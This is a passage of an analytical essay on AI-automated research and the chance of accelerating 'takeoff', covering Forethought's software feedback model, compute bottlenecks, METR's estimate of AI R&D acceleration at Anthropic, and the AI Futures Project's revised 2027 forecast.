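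| Hanson | Many small advances spread across many organizations | Wartime penicillin, computing hardware | SpaceX's lead in rocket launches |

The atomic bomb and the Atlantic flight count against a general rule that effort keeps progress smooth, because both were sudden jumps despite plenty of effort. But each had to meet a physical minimum before it could work, and AI research has no obvious counterpart. A coding agent that fails at a third of its tasks can still save a programmer time, so companies can sell it and learn from its failures. That favors Christiano's view of how AI will develop, up to the point where AI can do most research.

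A minimum could still arise from the way research tasks fit together. If AI does a share *f* of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, research speeds up by:

speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − f)

When AI does half of the work, research goes twice as fast. At 90% it goes ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. If AI's share rose steadily by ten percentage points a year, the four years from 10% to 50% would raise the speedup from 1.1 to 2, while the single year from 80% to 90% would raise it from 5 to 10. This would resemble aircraft before 1919, which improved for years with no effect on the Atlantic record. In practice the last gains would probably be smaller, since chips and experiments would become the limit.

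Secrecy can also make steady progress look like a jump. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released by early November. Each may have been a moderate improvement on the last. If Anthropic released only the third, outsiders would see all three improvements at once.

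### A product that does research

Older technologies helped improve themselves. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and engineers have long used computers to design better chips. But people still did the research, and a better steam engine could not replace an engineer.

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping up Moore's law took about 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Researchers often cite this as evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. But over the same four decades or so, the density of components on a chip doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times, so each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of density.

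If chips had been able to do that research themselves, these returns would have been high enough for progress to accelerate explosively. Progress did not accelerate this way, because doubling a chip's density did not double the number of chip engineers. But if an AI system could do the work of an AI researcher, a company could run as many copies as its computers allowed, and each improvement in efficiency would let it run more.

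### The software feedback loop

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, considers what would happen if AI systems fully automated AI research while the number of chips stayed fixed. Progress would then have to come from software, which includes training methods, data and model design. Forethought expects that a company would soon be able to run far more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today.

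Whether progress would keep accelerating after that depends on two opposing forces. Better software provides more research labor, but researchers make the easiest discoveries first, so further gains take more work. A simple version of the model is:

S = k·R^r

Here *S* is software efficiency, *R* is all the research done so far, *k* is a constant, and *r* is the number of times *S* doubles when *R* doubles. With full automation and a fixed stock of chips, the research done each month is proportional to *S*, so each doubling of *S* takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

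The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| Value of *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Takes twice as long | About 510 years |
| 0.8 | Takes 19% longer | 12 years |
| 1 | Takes the same time | 5 years |
| 1.2 | Takes 11% less time | 3 years |
| 2 | Takes 29% less time | 20 months |

Growth accelerates if *r* is greater than 1, meaning that each doubling of research effort more than doubles software efficiency. When *r* is 2, software efficiency becomes infinite in less than two years under the formula. Something would have to stop the growth before then, as something stopped the growth of warships. The threshold at *r* = 1 has the same form as the one in Fermi's reactor, and software efficiency does not jump on either side of it.

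Even when *r* is below 1, automation would speed up research at first, because so many new researchers would start work. Progress would then gradually slow.

To estimate *r*, Forethought compared how fast software had improved with how fast the number of human researchers had grown. The computing needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard had halved every 16 months. For programs that play games, it had halved every four months in Go and every 25 days in the video game Dota. For language models, the halving time was about eight months by one estimate (95% confidence interval 5 to 14) and 3.6 months by an informal estimate based on the price of running them. Forethought settled on about six months and concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which would make *r* greater than 1.

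The evidence is less encouraging for algorithms outside AI. In a broader survey, nearly half of algorithm families had barely become more efficient over several decades. AI may be an unusually productive field, or its researchers may still be finding the easy improvements.

### What if chips are the limit?

As the number of human researchers grew, companies also gave them far more computing power for experiments. An estimate of *r* that leaves out the added computing power can credit researchers with discoveries that depended on it.

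An invented example shows how much the result depends on whether computing power matters as well as researchers. Software efficiency doubles every six months, the number of researchers doubles every year, and the computing power for experiments doubles every six months. If only researchers matter, *r* is 2. If researchers and computing power matter equally, their combined input doubles 1.5 times a year while software efficiency doubles twice, for a ratio of 1.33. But once the stock of chips is fixed, doubling software efficiency doubles only the research labor, which is half of the input. The number to compare with 1 is then 1.33 × 0.5, or 0.67.

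| Assumption | Value to compare with 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only researchers matter | 2 | Accelerates |
| Experiments matter equally and stay equally expensive | 0.67 | Slows down |
| Experiments matter equally and become cheaper as software improves | 1.33 | Accelerates |

All three rows use the same growth rates, so data on past progress alone can't decide among them.

Forethought's treatment of limited computing power is closest to the third row. Forethought accepts that a fixed number of chips would slow progress by limiting how many experiments researchers could run at once. But more efficient algorithms have already reduced the computing power an experiment needs, and automated researchers could keep finding such improvements. A skeptic would answer that the most useful experiments are those at the scale of the best current models. Companies tend to use any computing power they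 free up to train larger models, so experiments at that scale may never need less of it.

The other obstacle Forethought examines is the months it takes to train each new model. A company whose software becomes four times as efficient can train the same model in a quarter of the time. It could also halve the training time and use the remaining twofold gain to make the model better. Training time would slow the feedback loop but need not stop it. In reality, the number of chips would also keep growing, making acceleration more likely than Forethought's model implies.

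### The evidence before November 2026

Until recently, the data showed little sign of this feedback. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked which best predicted held-out data. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four, but attributed it to reasoning models, not to AI that did research. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up overall progress much.

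Economists also began to model the loop in more detail. In July, METR published a note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham about a new paper on whether the feedback could become strong enough to make acceleration self-sustaining. In September, Cunningham and colleagues found that the acceleration was not yet self-sustaining.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, though METR's researchers would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3 times. They investigated for 11 weeks before publishing the assessment on November 5, interviewing about 15 employees and examining computing power, staffing, employee surveys, and test results for unreleased models.

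They guessed that AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Mowshowitz quotes their finding that the speedup came mainly from AI assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. They saw no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within 12 months, but they had little confidence in this because their view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as they learned more.

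*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The lower figure matters because a company can speed up by catching up with its rivals, even if the field as a whole doesn't speed up.

Another problem is that METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has no natural unit. Gaining twice as many points a year means twice the progress only if a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as one near the bottom. Research skill is accelerating on one of TasteVal's two measures but not on the other, which shows how much the choice of measure can matter.

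Employees' estimates are much higher. The Indian Express reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. This could still be consistent with a doubling of the overall pace. If progress depends equally on labor and experiments, and only labor becomes 12 times as productive, the pace rises by a factof the square root of 12, or about 3.5. If labor's share were about 28%, the pace would only double, since 12^0.28 is about 2.

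People may also overestimate their gains from AI tools. In a METR (2026) survey of users, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR gave tentative reasons to doubt even these figures.

METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic removed from the report had more than one plausible interpretation. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He also says that many of METR's conclusions match his own.

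According to KSL, METR thought Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

METR's result is compatible with the finding that the feedback was not self-sustaining. AI assistance can double the pace of research once, as hiring more researchers can, without making the next doubling come sooner. To show that the feedback sustains itself, researchers would have to find that the pace kept rising even when a company added no people or chips, and Anthropic was adding both.

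### AI Futures moves its forecast to 2027

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts earlier. The main milestone in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) is a "superhuman AI researcher," roughly the point at which a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's best human researchers and no AI. All the forecasters now expected this in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected the fastest progress, had previously given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

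They calculated from METR's figures that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. If the pace of progress doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the doubling, the result would be nearly the same, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7. Making each employee 1.7 times as productive would have a smaller effect. If labor and experiments matter equally, employees would have to become almost three times as productive to raise the overall pace that much.

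Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of their own productivity gains | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
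| Extend the rising research gains from each extra ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The forecasts mostly agree, but they are not independent. Several rely on data from the same company over the same few months, and a mistake in METR's estimate would affect more than one of them. The last is also fragile because it uses only the few model runs that match the speedup, which gives great weight to assumptions the forecasters had thought unlikely. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speedup by November at under 4%. When they also required the runs to show a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the forecast moved later.

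The forecasters say they published quickly and may have made errors, but they doubt that any would change the main conclusion. They could not determine why their earlier model was wrong. Others also underestimated the speedup. Mowshowitz says that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. He argues that the companies' statements had already suggested a larger one.

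A superhuman AI researcher is also much harder to achieve than rapid progress on tasks that a computer can check. Agents could keep doubling their scores on such tasks while remaining poor at choosing research questions. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real requests at OpenAI and Google is a reason to expect at least some delay between that progress and a superhuman researcher.

### How far the comparison with past technologies goes

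Past technologies give good reason to expect that AI systems will be useful but unreliable researchers before they are excellent ones. Progress can also become many times faster without a jump, so a smooth graph is weak evidence that progress will be slow. These patterns appear in very different technologies and do not depend on any particular theory of intelligence.

The frequency of past jumps is harder to apply to AI. Sempere's estimates imply only about a 1% chance of a big jump in a given five-year period for a technology chosen at random. But AI was not chosen at random, and the period in question is when it might begin to take over its own research.

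No trend in AI Impacts' collection measures a product that could replace the people improving it, so the collection can't be used to estimate *r* or to tell whether experiments would become cheap enough to keep the loop going. Answering those questions requires evidence from AI research itself, such as how much progress slows when a laboratory has the same staff but fewer chips.

History is also a poor guide to how long a burst of progress will last. The fastest growth in light intensity continued for about 15 years after the first laser, while the record temperature for superconductors rose quickly for only two years. In neither case could anyone have told from the early data when the growth would slow.

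Rapid progress inside AI companies may not spread as quickly to the rest of the economy. Self-driving cars took decades to go from the first long drives to a public service because a single failure could kill someone. An AI company can let its agents try thousands of experiments and discard the failures, and it can use a new model in its own research without any customer's approval. AI could therefore transform AI research years before it transforms medicine or transport, and the slow spread of earlier inventions would be weak evidence against a fast takeoff.
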